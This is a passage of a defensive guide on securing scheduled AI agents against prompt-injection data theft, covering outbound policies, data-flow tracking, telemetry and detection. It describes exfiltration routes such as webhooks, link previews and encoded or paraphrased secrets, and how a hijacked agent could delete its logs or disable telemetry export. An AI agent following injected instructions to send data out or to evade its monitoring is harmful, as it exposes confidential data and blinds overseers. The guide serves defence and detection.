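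Slack's restriction is less useful against a hijacked agent. According to Slack, it stops people on the network from signing in to unapproved workspaces, but posting to a webhook requires no sign-in. A defender can test whether the restriction stops such posts by using a webhook from a spare workspace, or block the webhook host if no task needs it.

Another approach is to keep account keys away from the agent. Maiti found 12 keys in one agent's shell settings and proposed storing them in a small helper program beside each agent. The agent sends its request to the helper, which adds the right key and forwards it. An attacker who hijacks the agent then has no key to steal from it. If the helper also discards any key the agent supplies, the attacker cannot use their own key to direct a request to their account.

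Claude Code's cloud environments have a similar feature called network secrets. Anthropic's proxy adds the key after the request has left the agent's virtual machine. However, saving a secret for a site generally lets the session reach that site even if the network settings would otherwise block it, so the owner has to count each secret as another entry on the allowlist.

### Limiting the channel, the request and the amount

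An agent using the right Slack account may still send data to the wrong channel. Slack's permissions don't prevent this, but a short posting script with one fixed channel does.

A Slack webhook is a convenient way to limit where an agent can post. It posts to the channel chosen when it was created, so a program with one webhook address and no other Slack login can post only there. The agent should not be able to read the address, and a decrypting proxy should permit only that exact address, not Slack's whole webhook host.

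The proxy can also allow requests that fetch something and block those that submit something, which stops ordinary file uploads. Data can still leave in a fetch request, because the address of the requested page or image can contain it. Superhuman's leak, for example, used an image request.

A size limit is more dependable because it holds whatever the data looks like. If a run can send at most n messages of s characters each, no more than n × s characters can leave through them. If an agent runs once each weekday and can send one 3,000-character message per run, stealing a 60,000-character contract would take 20 runs, or four weeks. A 40-character access key would still fit in the first message, alongside a normal summary. Maiti includes size and frequency limits in the helper that holds the keys.

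To upload a file to Slack, an agent first requests an upload address through Slack's connector and then sends the file's contents to that address. Blocking the agent's own network access may therefore prevent file uploads, although the agent can still post text through the connector. This depends on how the agent's software handles the second step, so it needs testing.

### Link previews and remote images

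A rule on the agent's own traffic doesn't cover requests that another program makes later, such as when Slack fetches a link to preview it. The sender can prevent that fetch by turning off two settings on each message, one for previews of text pages and one for previews of images, video and audio. The program that posts the message can do this every time. The model should not control these settings, because an injection could tell it to leave them on.

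That program should also remove web addresses from the text. Turning off the preview stops Slack from opening the link, but a colleague may still click it. If the summary needs links, the program can keep those that exactly match an address on the owner's list, such as the project's home page. Checking only the domain would repeat Superhuman's mistake.

For email and Teams messages, the company can block remote images or allow them only from sites where strangers cannot collect data. If the app on the user's computer fetches the image, the company's proxy can refuse the request. If the chat provider fetches it, the company must rely on the provider's settings or remove the image before sending the message.

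The attack on Copilot Cowork also depended on links that let anyone download a file. PromptArmor recommends a SharePoint policy that prevents the agent from getting such links. But the policy also restricts people, who can then view the affected files only in a browser and cannot download, print or sync them or open them in apps such as Word. Few companies could work that way all day, but the policy makes sense for a small set of very sensitive files.

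### Connector traffic leaves from the provider

A company's firewall cannot check what a cloud task sends, because that traffic never crosses the company's network. Connectors can bypass the firewall even when the agent runs on the user's own computer. According to Anthropic, calls to a remote connector start from Anthropic's cloud, whichever Claude app the person uses. The manager's original task ran on their own machine but would have posted to Slack from Anthropic's servers.

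| Traffic | Where it leaves from | Can the company's firewall check it? | Do Claude's network settings apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A command in a local task | The user's machine | Yes | Yes, if a sandbox or virtual machine filters it |
| A tool server on the user's machine | The user's machine | Yes | Not in Cowork |
| A remote connector, in a local or cloud task | Anthropic's servers | No | No |
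| A command in a cloud task | Anthropic's servers | No | Yes |
| Claude's use of the user's browser | The user's machine | Yes | No |

The last column matters because a cloud task with network access set to "None" could still send data out, which its owner may not expect. Anthropic states that connectors work without their sites being on the allowlist, so the task could send a Slack message. GitHub traffic also takes a separate route.

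Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about whether an organisation's network settings apply to web fetches in Cowork. The guide for Team and Enterprise plans lists web fetches as exempt, while the architecture overview describes a permission system that applies the settings to fetches in local sessions. Anthropic's *Web tools* covers a different setup, where a company connects the desktop app to its own model gateway and an allowlist applies to web fetches but not to searches that the model provider runs. Defenders who haven't tested their own version should assume that the network settings don't cover web fetches.

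The most useful remaining control is to remove the connector or block its sending tools. The company can also set controls in the service that receives the message. According to Slack's *Managing app approvals*, administrators on Enterprise plans can require approval before anyone installs an app. This keeps unapproved agents out of the workspace, but an approved agent can still post to the wrong channel.

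Restricting connector traffic by network address helps less. Slack can reject an app's requests if they come from outside an approved range, and Anthropic publishes the range its connectors use. But Anthropic's *Network requirements* says that its services share the range and that no customer can have a dedicated address. The restriction could stop a thief from using a stolen login from a server outside the range, but it could not distinguish one Claude customer from another.

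The account linked to a connector also needs checking. Anthropic allows people who are logged in to Claude with a company account to link a personal account to a connector. If a user links a personal Slack workspace while on the company's network, a Slack restriction on that network may block the sign-in, because it happens in their browser. If they link it from home, later messages will bypass the restriction because they go from Anthropic to Slack, not through the company's network.

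A company that wants to inspect these messages can route them through its own network by using a tool server on the user's machine or a posting script. It then has to maintain another program that has access to the machine. For Cowork, an organisation can also turn off cloud sessions, but this moves only the agent and its commands out of the cloud, while remote connectors still run from Anthropic's servers.

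### Inspecting the contents

Content inspection searches an outgoing message for data that should not leave. The simplest filters look for patterns, such as the fixed characters at the start of many access keys. Payment card numbers can be recognized by their check digit, which rules out nine in ten random numbers. Other filters compare the message with phrases taken from confidential documents.

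These filters are good at catching accidental leaks and undisguised theft, but an attacker who controls an agent can tell it to send the data in another form. RememberAll encoded its stolen files, so a filter would have had to decode them before it could find a password. A filter can try the common encodings, but an attacker can invent a new one and explain it to the agent in a sentence. The attacker can also split a secret across several messages so that no single message contains enough to match.

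Paraphrased data is even harder to detect. Suppose a confidential budget totals £240,000, and the agent writes that the client can afford "a little under a quarter of a million". The message reveals the approximate total without repeating any of the document's text. A second language model might recognise the leak, but it would be reading text an attacker may have written, so it could also be hijacked by injected instructions.

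A stricter filter also blocks more legitimate work. If a company has 20 nightly tasks and the filter wrongly blocks 1 per cent of their messages, one task will fail about every five nights, and its owner will want an exception. A sensible approach is to block exact matches for known passwords and keys, which should almost never appear in a report, and to rely on destination controls for everything else.

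### Tracking private data through a run

Data-flow tracking records where information came from and uses that record to decide where it may go. Encoding or rewording a secret does not help the attacker, because the new text keeps the restrictions of its source.

The simplest version uses one marker for the whole run. Once the agent opens a private file, the software marks the run as private and blocks it from sending anything outside. This would have stopped most of the thefts described so far, but it would also block every nightly summary, because that task has to read private email before it can post.

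A more precise version gives each source a list of people who may read it. Text made from several sources may go only to people who are on every list. In symbols, if R₁ to Rₖ are the permitted readers of the k sources, the permitted readers of the result are

R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₖ.

Suppose only the team and client A can read one email, and only the team and client B can read another. A summary of both can go to the team but not to either client. An injection in client A's email could put client B's prices in the summary, but the software would block the agent from posting it in a channel that client A can read.

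A language model mixes everything it has read. After it opens both emails, any sentence it writes might contain something from either, so the software has to apply both lists to all of its later output. The permitted audience shrinks with each new source, and by the end of a long run the agent may not be allowed to send anything to anyone.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by extending Willison's split between two models. One model receives only the user's request and turns it into a short program. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from emails and documents. The software that runs the program tracks the source of each value separately and checks every tool call against a policy before running it. An address taken from one email therefore does not restrict a message that never uses it.

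The CaMeL system completed 77 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that includes office work, with provable security. An undefended system completed 84 per cent. CaMeL therefore completed about one-twelfth fewer tasks, a loss many owners would accept for an unattended run. Its security still depends on the policy it enforces, and CaMeL will allow an agent to post to a channel that an outsider can read if the policy permits it.

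*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a related system, Fides, which labels data by confidentiality and trustworthiness. Fides can hide a tool's result from the main model so that the result's labels don't restrict everything the agent does afterwards.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) focuses on where to enforce such policies. Its system, Omega, interprets the rules outside the agent and checks tool calls before they run and messages before they are sent. It also records the input, context and policy behind each output. In a benchmark for MCP tools, Omega prevented a range of attacks while preserving the agents' functions. It is a large system for a nightly summary job because it needs processors that protect their memory even from the cloud provider.

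The owner of a scheduled task can get much of the benefit by setting restrictions by hand, because the task is more predictable than a conversation with an assistant. The nightly summary reads the same sources and posts to the same channel every time. The manager can therefore restrict all its output to the project team, the only people allowed to see its most restricted source, and make sure that the sending program can reach nobody else.

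### An outbound policy for the nightly summary

A separate sending program lets the task post to the team's channel again, so the manager no longer has to send each draft by hand. The agent itself must still be unable to post. The manager runs the agent under its own computer account so that the agent's network rules don't interfere with the manager's browsing, and the posting script runs under a third account.

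The policy reads:

1. The agent may contact Anthropic, using the company's organisation, and nothing else. The proxy refuses all other requests without asking anyone, and it handles all name lookups.
2. The agent may read the project mailbox through its connector. The connector's sending tools stay blocked, as do commands and web tools. The task has no other connectors.
3. The agent may save one text file containing the summary. It cannot read or change the posting script or the webhook address.
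4. The script may post that file to the team's internal channel, through one webhook. The channel has no members from other organisations.
5. The script may post one message each weekday, of at most 3,000 characters. It removes web addresses and turns off both kinds of preview. If the text is too long, it posts nothing and notifies the manager.

The table shows what would happen if an injection took over the agent and tried each way out.

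| Way out | What blocks it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An unfamiliar server | The agent has no commands or web tools, and the proxy refuses the address | Another network route that bypasses the proxy |
| A trusted service, with the attacker's account | Anthropic rejects other organisations, and the proxy refuses other services | A proxy that does not decrypt the request or overwrite the header |
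| A message through the user's connector | The task has no Slack connector, and the mail connector cannot send | A mistake in Anthropic's tool settings, which the company's proxy would not catch |
| A webhook | The agent cannot contact Slack, and the script knows only one webhook | An attacker who can edit the script or its settings |
| A link preview or embedded image | The script removes addresses and turns previews off | An address disguised well enough to pass the script, which a colleague then opens |

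The agent can still put private data in the summary. Up to 3,000 characters could reach the team's channel each weekday, in any encoding the attacker chooses. The size limit and the small notes folder reduce what an attacker with access to the channel could collect.

The mail connector is the weakest part of this policy because its traffic leaves from Anthropic's servers, and only Anthropic's settings stop it from sending mail. The manager could replace it with a second script that copies new project mail into a folder before the agent starts. The agent would then have no connectors, and all its traffic would pass through the company's proxy. Someone would have to maintain that script too, and the proxy would still have to let the agent send the mail to Anthropic, where the model processes it.

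## Recording what an unattended run did

If somebody unblocks the mail connector's sending tools, a hijacked run of the nightly summary could email a contract to a stranger while the manager is asleep. The company's proxy would record only ordinary traffic to Anthropic, so investigators would have to rely on other records the company had already arranged to keep.

### What an investigator needs to establish

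An investigator needs to know which task started the run, what it read, what data it sent and where, whose identity it used, and what approved each action. No single record covers all of this.

| Question | Where to look first | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Which task started the run? | The provider's audit interface, or the operating system's log of scheduled jobs | The saved instruction, if the telemetry includes prompts |
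| What did it read? | Agent telemetry that includes tool inputs | Endpoint records of the files that programs opened |
| What did it send? | The message in the chat service, or the provider's transcript | Agent telemetry, which may cut long text short |
| Where did the data go? | The proxy log for commands and web requests, and the chat service's records for connectors | Endpoint records of network connections |
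| Whose identity did it use? | Agent telemetry | The connected service's audit log |
| What approved each action? | Agent telemetry | The task's permission settings on that date |

Endpoint records come from the detection software on each computer. In *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic*, Niemi describes matching them to agent telemetry by time and computer. The telemetry shows which command the agent ran, and the endpoint records show what the command did. If the agent runs a script that searches the home folder for passwords, the telemetry may contain one command, while the endpoint records may contain dozens of file reads. The provider's transcripts have the same limit as telemetry, because local transcripts cover Claude's instructions and replies but not what happened on the device, according to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*.

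The company has no endpoint records for a cloud task, and its proxy log misses connector traffic from any task. The connected service's log may then be the best evidence of what data left. That log is more useful if the agent has its own account. Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for Slack channels, posts as the Claude app and uses service accounts that the company creates for other tools, according to Anthropic's *Review what Claude Tag has done*. An investigator can therefore separate its actions from a person's in those tools' audit logs. With an ordinary connector, the agent's actions and the manager's both appear under the manager's name.

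### Telemetry events and identifiers

Agent telemetry is the stream of event records that an agent product sends to the monitoring system of the company using it. Claude Code and Cowork both use OpenTelemetry, a common standard for such records, and send them to a collector, which is a server that the company runs or rents. Neither product exports any records to the company until someone sets up the export.

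In a scheduled run, the saved instruction serves as the prompt, so the sequence begins with a prompt event. Each call to the model adds a request event with the model's name, the number of tokens and the estimated cost. When the agent tries to use a tool, a decision event records whether the software accepted the call. Only accepted calls produce a result event, which records whether the tool worked, how long it took and how much data it returned.

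Cowork also exports events for model responses and errors. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the telemetry guide for Claude Code, lists further events for connecting to a tool server, changing the permission mode, installing a plugin and using a skill. These events would help an investigator find the day a malicious skill arrived.

Several identifiers join the events into one sequence:

| Identifier | What it joins | What to watch for |
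|---|---|---|
| `session.id` | All events in one session | Clearing the conversation in Claude Code starts a new session |
| `prompt.id` | Everything the agent did in response to one prompt | A session with several prompts has several of these |
| `tool_use_id` | The decision and the result for one tool call | Claude Code's guide documents it, but an older attribute list for Cowork does not include it |
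| `request_id` | A model request and the matching entry in Claude Code's local transcript | The transcript format can change with any release |
| `event.sequence` | The order of events | It restarts when the program restarts |

In current versions, a resumed session keeps its identifier but its sequence number restarts, although Niemi treats that number as a counter that only rises within a session. An investigator should therefore sort events by time and use the sequence number only to order events with the same timestamp.

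The approval field is also easy to misread. In Cowork and command-line runs, a call that matches a saved "always allow" has the source `user_permanent`, the same value as the owner's original click, so seeing it at 1 a.m. does not mean that somebody was at the keyboard. The value `config` covers automatic decisions based on company policy, the owner's rules, the permission mode or the tool's own safety, and the event does not record which one applied. The investigator therefore needs a copy of the settings from that night. Newer versions of Cowork also record the permission mode and, when Auto mode's classifier checks a call, its verdict.

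Claude Code's standard fields identify the session and usually the user, but not the scheduled task. For a command-line job, the owner can add the task's name as a custom field, which Claude Code attaches to every event. If the job logs in with an API key instead of a Claude account, the owner should also add a user name, because otherwise the events identify only the installation and the session.

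### Content capture and its defaults

Content capture is a telemetry setting that adds prompts, file paths and tool inputs to the metadata. Anthropic's *Telemetry and egress* lists five categories that an administrator can choose for the Claude desktop app:

| Category | What it adds | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| `userPrompts` | The text of prompts, including the saved instruction | Which task ran |
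| `assistantResponses` | The model's written replies | What the agent reported doing |
| `toolDetails` | Tool inputs, such as file paths, commands, web addresses and message text | What it opened, what it sent and where |
| `toolContent` | What the tools returned | What the files and emails contained, perhaps including the injection |
| `rawApiBodies` | Full requests to the model and its responses | Nearly everything the model read and wrote |

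Content capture is off by default in current versions of the desktop app, according to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*. Claude Code's equivalent settings are also off by default. Some older versions of the desktop app send prompts, responses and tool inputs if nobody has set the policy. To make sure a device sends only metadata, an administrator has to set the policy to an empty list. The app treats an empty text value as if the policy were not set.

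Older guides describe different defaults. Niemi writes that Cowork includes prompts and tool details automatically, but it no longer does. A company that followed this advice and later updated the app may have lost that content from its records without changing any settings. Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork* and Borah warned that the Compliance API excluded Cowork, but that is no longer true either.

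Claude Code's telemetry truncates long messages even with tool details on. It cuts each value in a tool's input after 512 characters and limits the whole input to about 4,000, although it exports shell commands in full. A hijacked run could post an ordinary summary with a password past the cutoff, and the telemetry would not record the password. An investigator would need the message itself or a transcript to see it.

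### Cloud scheduled tasks export metadata only

The content-capture policy covers Cowork sessions that people start from the desktop app, including those that run in the cloud, but it does not cover scheduled tasks that run in the cloud. Anthropic states that telemetry from these tasks carries only metadata, even if a customer has turned on content capture for desktop sessions. A customer can therefore have full records of sessions that somebody could have watched but not of unattended cloud runs.

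This affects most new Cowork tasks, because Cowork runs them in the cloud by default. Events from these tasks still arrive with times, tool names and approvals, so someone may not notice that the file paths and destinations are missing until they need them. Administrators should also test any task that uses a local folder, because the agent may run in the cloud even though the files are on the user's disk.

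On Enterprise plans, the Compliance API partly fills the gap by providing a transcript of each cloud run of a Cowork scheduled task. The transcript includes the prompt, the responses, and the tool calls and results, but omits the model's private reasoning and any images. The API shortens each tool input and result to 10,000 bytes by default but can return about a megabyte on request, which is enough to recover most messages that telemetry would cut short.

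Filtering the API's list of cloud sessions by the manager's user ID will not find these runs, because Anthropic records an automated agent as each run's owner and lists the person who started it in a separate field. The session record can also include the ID of the scheduled task that started the session, according to the Korean edition of Anthropic's API reference, *원격 세션 목록 조회*. That ID can be missing, and the task may no longer exist, so the company should keep its own list that matches task IDs to names and owners.

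The Compliance API does not return Claude Code's cloud tasks at all, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*. Investigators would have to use any telemetry the affected company receives, the past runs in the owner's account and the logs of connected services. A company that needs a central transcript of every run should keep sensitive work out of these tasks.

### The same run with and without content

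Suppose the project manager had created the original nightly summary in Cowork as a task that runs on the manager's own computer. One night, an email with injected instructions takes over the run. The records below are invented and leave out the model requests and separate decision events. Every event also includes the manager's email address, the project folder's path, and the same session and prompt identifiers.

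With metadata only, the company would receive this:

| Event | Time | Type | Tool | Data returned | Approval source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01:00:03 | Prompt, 212 characters | | | |
| 2 | 01:00:11 | Tool result | `mcp_tool` | 18,400 bytes | `user_permanent` |
| 3 | 01:00:19 | Tool result | `Read` | 9,100 bytes | `config` |
| 4 | 01:00:22 | Tool result | `Read` | 310 bytes | `config` |
| 5 | 01:00:35 | Tool result | `mcp_tool` | 160 bytes | `user_permanent` |
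| 6 | 01:00:49 | Tool result | `mcp_tool` | 160 bytes | `user_permanent` |

The label `mcp_tool` stands for any tool from a connector the user added. Events 5 and 6 could each be a Slack message or a mail search with no results. If the task normally uses connectors twice a night, the third call is suspicious, but the record does not show what it did.

With prompts and tool details switched on, the same events would also contain this:

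| Event | Added content |
|---|---|
| 1 | The saved instruction: summarise the folder and new mail, and post to the team's channel |
| 2 | Gmail connector, with a search for mail received since the previous run |
| 3 | The path of the project budget |
| 4 | The path of a settings file |
| 5 | Slack connector, with the name of a channel shared with a client and a message containing a password |
| 6 | Slack connector, with the team's channel and the first 512 characters of the summary |

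Events 4 and 5 now show the theft but not its cause, because tool details include what the agent requested but not what it received. The injected email would appear in the telemetry only if the company also captured tool content, though it may still be in the manager's mailbox.

| Question | Metadata only | With prompts and tool details |
|---|---|---|
| Which task started the run? | A guess from the time and folder | Yes, from the saved instruction |
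| What did it read? | Two files of known size and possibly some mail | The two files and the mail search, but not their contents |
| What did it send? | No | The start of each message |
| Where did the data go? | No | Yes |
| Whose identity did it use? | The manager's | The manager's |
| What approved each action? | Saved permissions and automatic rules | The same, and which connector tool each permission covered |

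If the manager had let the task run in the cloud, the telemetry would have stopped at the first version. On an Enterprise plan, the investigator could recover the rest from the transcript. A Team plan doesn't provide transcripts through the API, so the investigator would have to open the run in the manager's account or find the message in Slack.

### How OpenClaw records its jobs

OpenClaw keeps an audit ledger of agent runs and tool actions, and turns it on by default because a log started after an incident would not include it. The ledger contains identities, times, tool names and outcomes, but never prompts, tool inputs or results. An investigator can use it to establish that a job used a messaging tool at 3 a.m., but not what the job sent.

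Message records are a separate option, off by default. They leave out message text and replace account and conversation identifiers with pseudonyms, so an investigator cannot read the destination directly from them. They also miss messages that a plugin sends by itself, which is how a malicious plugin would probably send data.

OpenClaw's run history shows blocked actions more clearly than the "succeeded" status of a Claude Code cloud task. According to OpenClaw's *CLI commands*, the history gives the reason a command was denied instead of marking the run as successful. The chat history is less reliable, because a job that returns only a particular code word posts nothing there.

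| Record | Contents by default | Location | Retention by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude telemetry | Metadata | The company's collector | The company decides |
| Claude transcripts through the Compliance API | Prompts, responses, tool calls and results | Anthropic's servers | Six years for sessions on users' machines, no set period for cloud sessions |
| OpenClaw audit ledger | Metadata | A database on the agent's machine | 30 days, up to 100,000 rows |
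| OpenClaw transcripts of separate job sessions | The session's messages and tool calls | The agent's machine | 24 hours |

The row limit on the audit ledger matters only if OpenClaw writes more than about 3,300 rows a day. The 24-hour limit on transcripts matters more, because the transcript of a theft early on Saturday would be gone by Monday morning. OpenClaw can export telemetry, including content, to an outside collector, but both the export and the content are off by default.

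### Keeping records out of the agent's reach

A hijacked agent that can run commands may be able to change any file its user account can write to, including its own logs. Claude Code stores local transcripts in the user's home folder and deletes most of them after 30 days by default. OpenClaw keeps its job definitions, run history and audit ledger in one database on the machine where it runs. An attacker who gains write access to that database could delete both the job and the evidence of its runs.

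Telemetry quickly copies a record of the agent's activity off the machine. Claude Code sends events every five seconds by default, so an attacker who later deletes the local files would not remove the copies in the collector. Events from the last few seconds may be lost if the attacker stops the program. Anthropic recommends giving the agent's machine a credential that can only send events. Someone who steals it cannot read or delete earlier records but may be able to add false ones, so investigators should compare telemetry with records the agent does not write.

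The agent must also be unable to change where its records go. Claude Code lets administrators fix the collector's address in managed settings, which override the user's own. Administrators should lock the event export setting as well, because otherwise a hijacked run could turn export off in the user's settings and stop the logging of every later run.

Anthropic builds its transcripts of local sessions from the requests that reach its servers, so a program on the user's machine cannot alter them afterwards. A person can still delete a cloud session, and the Compliance API then stops returning it. A thief with the manager's login might be able to do the same, so the company should copy important transcripts to its own archive. The company also has to turn on the Compliance API before an incident, because Anthropic does not record transcripts of local sessions while the API is off.

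### When records never arrive

If the network blocks the address that receives telemetry, the task can keep running while its records are lost. The nightly summary's outbound policy would cause this by accident, because its first rule lets the agent contact only Anthropic. The proxy would refuse the telemetry along with any stolen data. Niemi warns that a blocked telemetry export fails silently. The manager would still get the summary each morning, and the security team might take the missing events to mean that nothing had happened.

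The manager should add the company's collector to the list of permitted destinations. Cowork now adds the address to its sandbox's list automatically, but the company's firewall still has to allow it. A hijacked agent could then also send data to the collector, but an outsider without access to the collector could not read it there.

Cloud sessions have stricter requirements because their events come from Anthropic's servers. The collector must be reachable from the public internet at an HTTPS address that uses a domain name rather than an IP address. An administrator can still save an address that does not meet these requirements, and sessions on users' computers may then report normally while cloud sessions send nothing. Events can also go missing if the collector uses an unusual port or accepts only gRPC, a transport protocol that Cowork's export does not support.

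After setting up the export, the administrator should run each kind of task once and check that its prompt event arrives. From then on, the list of tasks shows how many runs to expect. A task scheduled for every weekday should produce about 20 sessions in a four-week month. If only 12 appear, the administrator should find out why, even if none of them looks suspicious.

### The privacy cost of full capture

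Recording the full content of a run creates a second copy of the data the company is trying to protect. For the nightly summary, that copy could include clients' emails, the budget and any password the agent reads. Security staff who have no access to the manager's mailbox could read its contents in the log, and a thief who broke into the log could collect material from many tasks at once. Anthropic warns that its local transcripts do not mask credentials or personal data.

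The metadata in Cowork's telemetry always includes the user's email address and the paths of connected folders, so it is not anonymous. Folder names can also reveal clients or redundancy plans, and error messages may repeat part of the request that caused them. The company can remove these details at the collector, but an investigator would need the email address and folder paths.

Cowork's content-capture policy applies to the whole device, so turning it on for the nightly summary would also record the manager's daytime Cowork sessions, unless the task runs on a separate computer. Capturing only tool details is a reasonable compromise, because it shows files and destinations without storing whole documents, although it still stores the start of each message.

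Anthropic recommends the Compliance API over telemetry for retrieving content. A company on an Enterprise plan can limit telemetry to metadata and fetch a transcript when a run looks suspicious, which avoids copying every email into the monitoring system. But the monitoring system then cannot react to a strange file path or channel as it happens, so this works best for tasks with firm limits on where they can send data.

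## Detecting theft from the records

A company with hundreds of scheduled tasks cannot read every night's records, so it needs rules that pick out the few runs worth reading. Each rule checks for a signal, something that happens more often in hijacked runs than in clean ones, though most signals appear in both.

### Six signals and the records they need

| Signal | Record that shows it | Common innocent cause |
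|---|---|---|
| A new or changed schedule | The operating system's log of jobs, the agent's own job list, or the file that holds a local task's instruction | A user asked for a reminder or edited a task |
| A file read outside the task's folder | Telemetry with tool details, or endpoint records | The instruction refers to a shared template |
| A first-seen destination, workspace or channel | The proxy log, the chat service's log, or telemetry with tool details | A new client |
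| A sensitive read followed by an outbound message | Telemetry with tool details, joined by session | The task's ordinary work |
| A scheduled run with notifications turned off | The job's settings | A clean-up job with nothing to report |
| Any use of a canary file | Endpoint records, outgoing messages, or the login records for a decoy account | Backup or antivirus software reading the disk |

A sensitive read followed by a message is the weakest of these signals by itself, because the original nightly summary does the same thing when it runs normally. It becomes useful when the same run also sends to a new place or opens a file outside the project folder. Disabled notifications are also weak evidence alone, because many harmless jobs have them turned off, as RememberAll's did. They are useful only when the job also contacts an outside address.

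A first-seen rule should compare channel identifiers rather than names, because people rename channels. If a colleague opens the team's existing channel to a client company, the rule won't trigger, because the summary still goes to the same channel, even though outsiders can now read it. The defender needs a separate alert for when an outside organisation joins any channel that a task posts to.

Three of the six signals depend on file paths and destinations, which metadata-only telemetry mostly lacks. Searches copied from older guides can therefore mislead a defender. For example, Niemi gives a search for every Slack call the agents made, but it looks in the tool parameters. Without content capture, it would return nothing even if agents had used Slack.

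### How the signals relate to MITRE ATT&CK

ATT&CK is MITRE's catalogue of techniques for attacking computer systems in general. Many security products label their alerts with ATT&CK entry numbers, so a defender may already have detection rules for three parts of this kind of theft.

| ATT&CK entry | What MITRE suggests looking for | What this can miss with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled Task/Job (T1053) | A job that someone creates or changes, followed by an unusual program starting | Jobs in an agent's own scheduler or on a provider's servers |
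| Automated Exfiltration (T1020) | A scheduled job or background program that keeps sending data to an outside address | Connector traffic from a provider's servers |
| Exfiltration Over Webhook (T1567.004) | An unusual program that reads files and then posts to a webhook | An agent that reads files and posts to Slack every day |

The first entry, MITRE's *Scheduled Task/Job* (2017), long predates these agents, though MITRE last revised it in May 2026. MITRE's *Cross-Platform Behavioral Detection of Scheduled Task/Job Abuse* (2025) gives the matching detection advice. On Windows, it relies on security event 4698, which records a new scheduled task. MITRE's *Scheduled Job Creation* also lists event 4702, which records a change to an existing task. On Linux and macOS, the defender watches the files and folders that define cron and launchd jobs.

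These records would probably have caught the job in Zenity's demonstration but missed RememberAll's, because it was in OpenClaw's own scheduler. A defender therefore has to collect the agents' job lists separately and compare each with the previous day's copy. For Claude's local tasks, a defender can detect any later edit to an approved instruction file by checking its fingerprint, a short code computed from the file's contents.

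RememberAll's uploads fit the second entry better, because a script on the machine made them. But MITRE's *Automated Exfiltration Detection Strategy* (2025) gives "every 5 minutes" as its example of a repeating interval. A rule that checks only the past hour can't detect a job that repeats daily, so for nightly tasks it has to cover at least several days.

MITRE's webhook entry, *Exfiltration Over Web Service* (2023), names Slack, Discord and webhook.site. Its detection advice for Windows relies on the post coming from an unusual program, such as PowerShell. Coding agents run shell commands all day, so a post from a shell is less unusual than it was. MITRE's *Detection Strategy for Exfiltration Over Webhook* (2025) adds a list of webhook domains to watch, but if a company sends its own reports through Slack webhooks, those reports would trigger the rule. Knowing which task made the post,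 and whether that task has used the webhook before, helps more than knowing which program made it.

MITRE's *Automated Exfiltration* states that preventive controls cannot easily stop the technique, because it abuses ordinary features of the system. That is a fair assessment for a task that has to write to many people, but it overstates the difficulty for a task with one fixed destination, where a posting script can restrict messages to that destination.

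### Canary files

A canary file is a decoy with no legitimate use, so reading or sending it is suspicious. The settings file that Ben Moha planted to test RememberAll was a canary.

A defender can detect the theft of a canary at three points. The earliest is when a program opens the file. Windows can log each time a file is opened, but only if an administrator has chosen to audit that file. Auditing a whole disk would produce more events than a security team could review, but auditing one decoy produces very few. The alert rule has to ignore backup, antivirus and search-indexing programs, which open every file.

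The defender can next detect theft when the contents leave, by putting a unique string in the file beforehand and searching outgoing messages for it. The search should also cover Base64, the encoding that RememberAll used. Base64 converts three bytes at a time, so the same string can come out in three forms, depending on where it falls in the file. The search should include all three as well as the original.

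The last chance to detect the theft is when the thief uses what they stole. If the decoy contains a key to an account with no permissions, any attempt to log in with that key raises an alert. This works even when the company has no record of the run, so it is useful for cloud tasks. However, the alert comes after the theft, and only if the thief tries the key.

The right decoy depends on how the thief chooses files. A decoy settings file would have caught RememberAll, but probably not the attack on Claude Cowork, which took the largest file, or the one on Copilot Cowork, which took the most recent documents. To catch those two, the defender needs one decoy larger than any real document and another that a script saves again every day to keep it recent.

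The nightly summary task reads its whole folder, so a decoy there would raise an alert every night. The decoy's contents might also end up in the summary. A decoy works better somewhere the agent can reach but has no reason to open.

### Comparing a task with its own past

Activity at night is a traditional warning sign. Splunk's *Analytics Story* explains that scheduling lets attackers act when people are less likely to be watching, and MITRE suggests looking for cron jobs set for unusual hours. This makes sense on an office computer that nobody uses after six.

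For an agent meant to run at night, the hour reveals almost nothing. The strength of a signal is its likelihood ratio:

P(signal | hijacked run) / P(signal | clean run).

The nightly summary runs at 1 a.m. whether or not somebody has hijacked it, so the probability of seeing a 1 a.m. run is 1 in both cases and the likelihood ratio is 1. Seeing the run therefore doesn't change the odds of a theft. A rule that flags 90 per cent of hijacked runs and 1 per cent of clean ones has a ratio of 90.

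The time at which a scheduled job was created helps detect theft. A job created at 1:02 a.m., during an agent's run and with nobody at the keyboard, needs an explanation, even though it is ordinary for jobs to run at that hour.

Comparing a run with the task's own past runs is a stronger check than a company-wide rule, because a scheduled task repeats itself. The nightly summary opens the same folder, uses the same few tools and posts one message of about the same length to one channel. Posting in a client's channel may be common across the company but new for this task, so a baseline for the task would flag a post that a company-wide rule would have to allow.

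*TraceAegis* (2025) builds a profile of this kind from an agent's tool calls alone. It uses the order of the calls and each tool's input and output, which a company can collect at a gateway without seeing the agent's prompts or reasoning. *MCPShield* (2026) compares a recent window of tool use with an earlier one and checks for a fixed list of changes, including a new domain and a read of a sensitive file. A language model, instructed that change alone is not malicious, then scores the drift from 1 to 5. The instruction is sensible because a new client can change a task's files, recipients and message length in one week.

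*Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) tested fixed and adaptive limits on simulated workflows with planted cases of goal drift, safety violations, loss of user trust and sudden costs. The adaptive limits detected these problems sooner. The result supports adaptive baselines in general, but the test did not include data theft.

A baseline built from runs that include theft will treat the theft as normal. RememberAll stole files from its first day, so none of its runs would have stood out from the others. A patient attacker could also change a task a little each night until the theft fell within the baseline. Comparing each run with the written record from the task's review, as well as with the task's history, guards against both problems. The written record also covers new tasks, which have no history.

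Baselines can also shift when the provider changes the model. A new model may open files in a different order or write longer messages, which would change the records of hundreds of tasks on the same night. If they all change together, the new model is a more likely cause than an attacker.

### Why a daily volume limit misses slow theft

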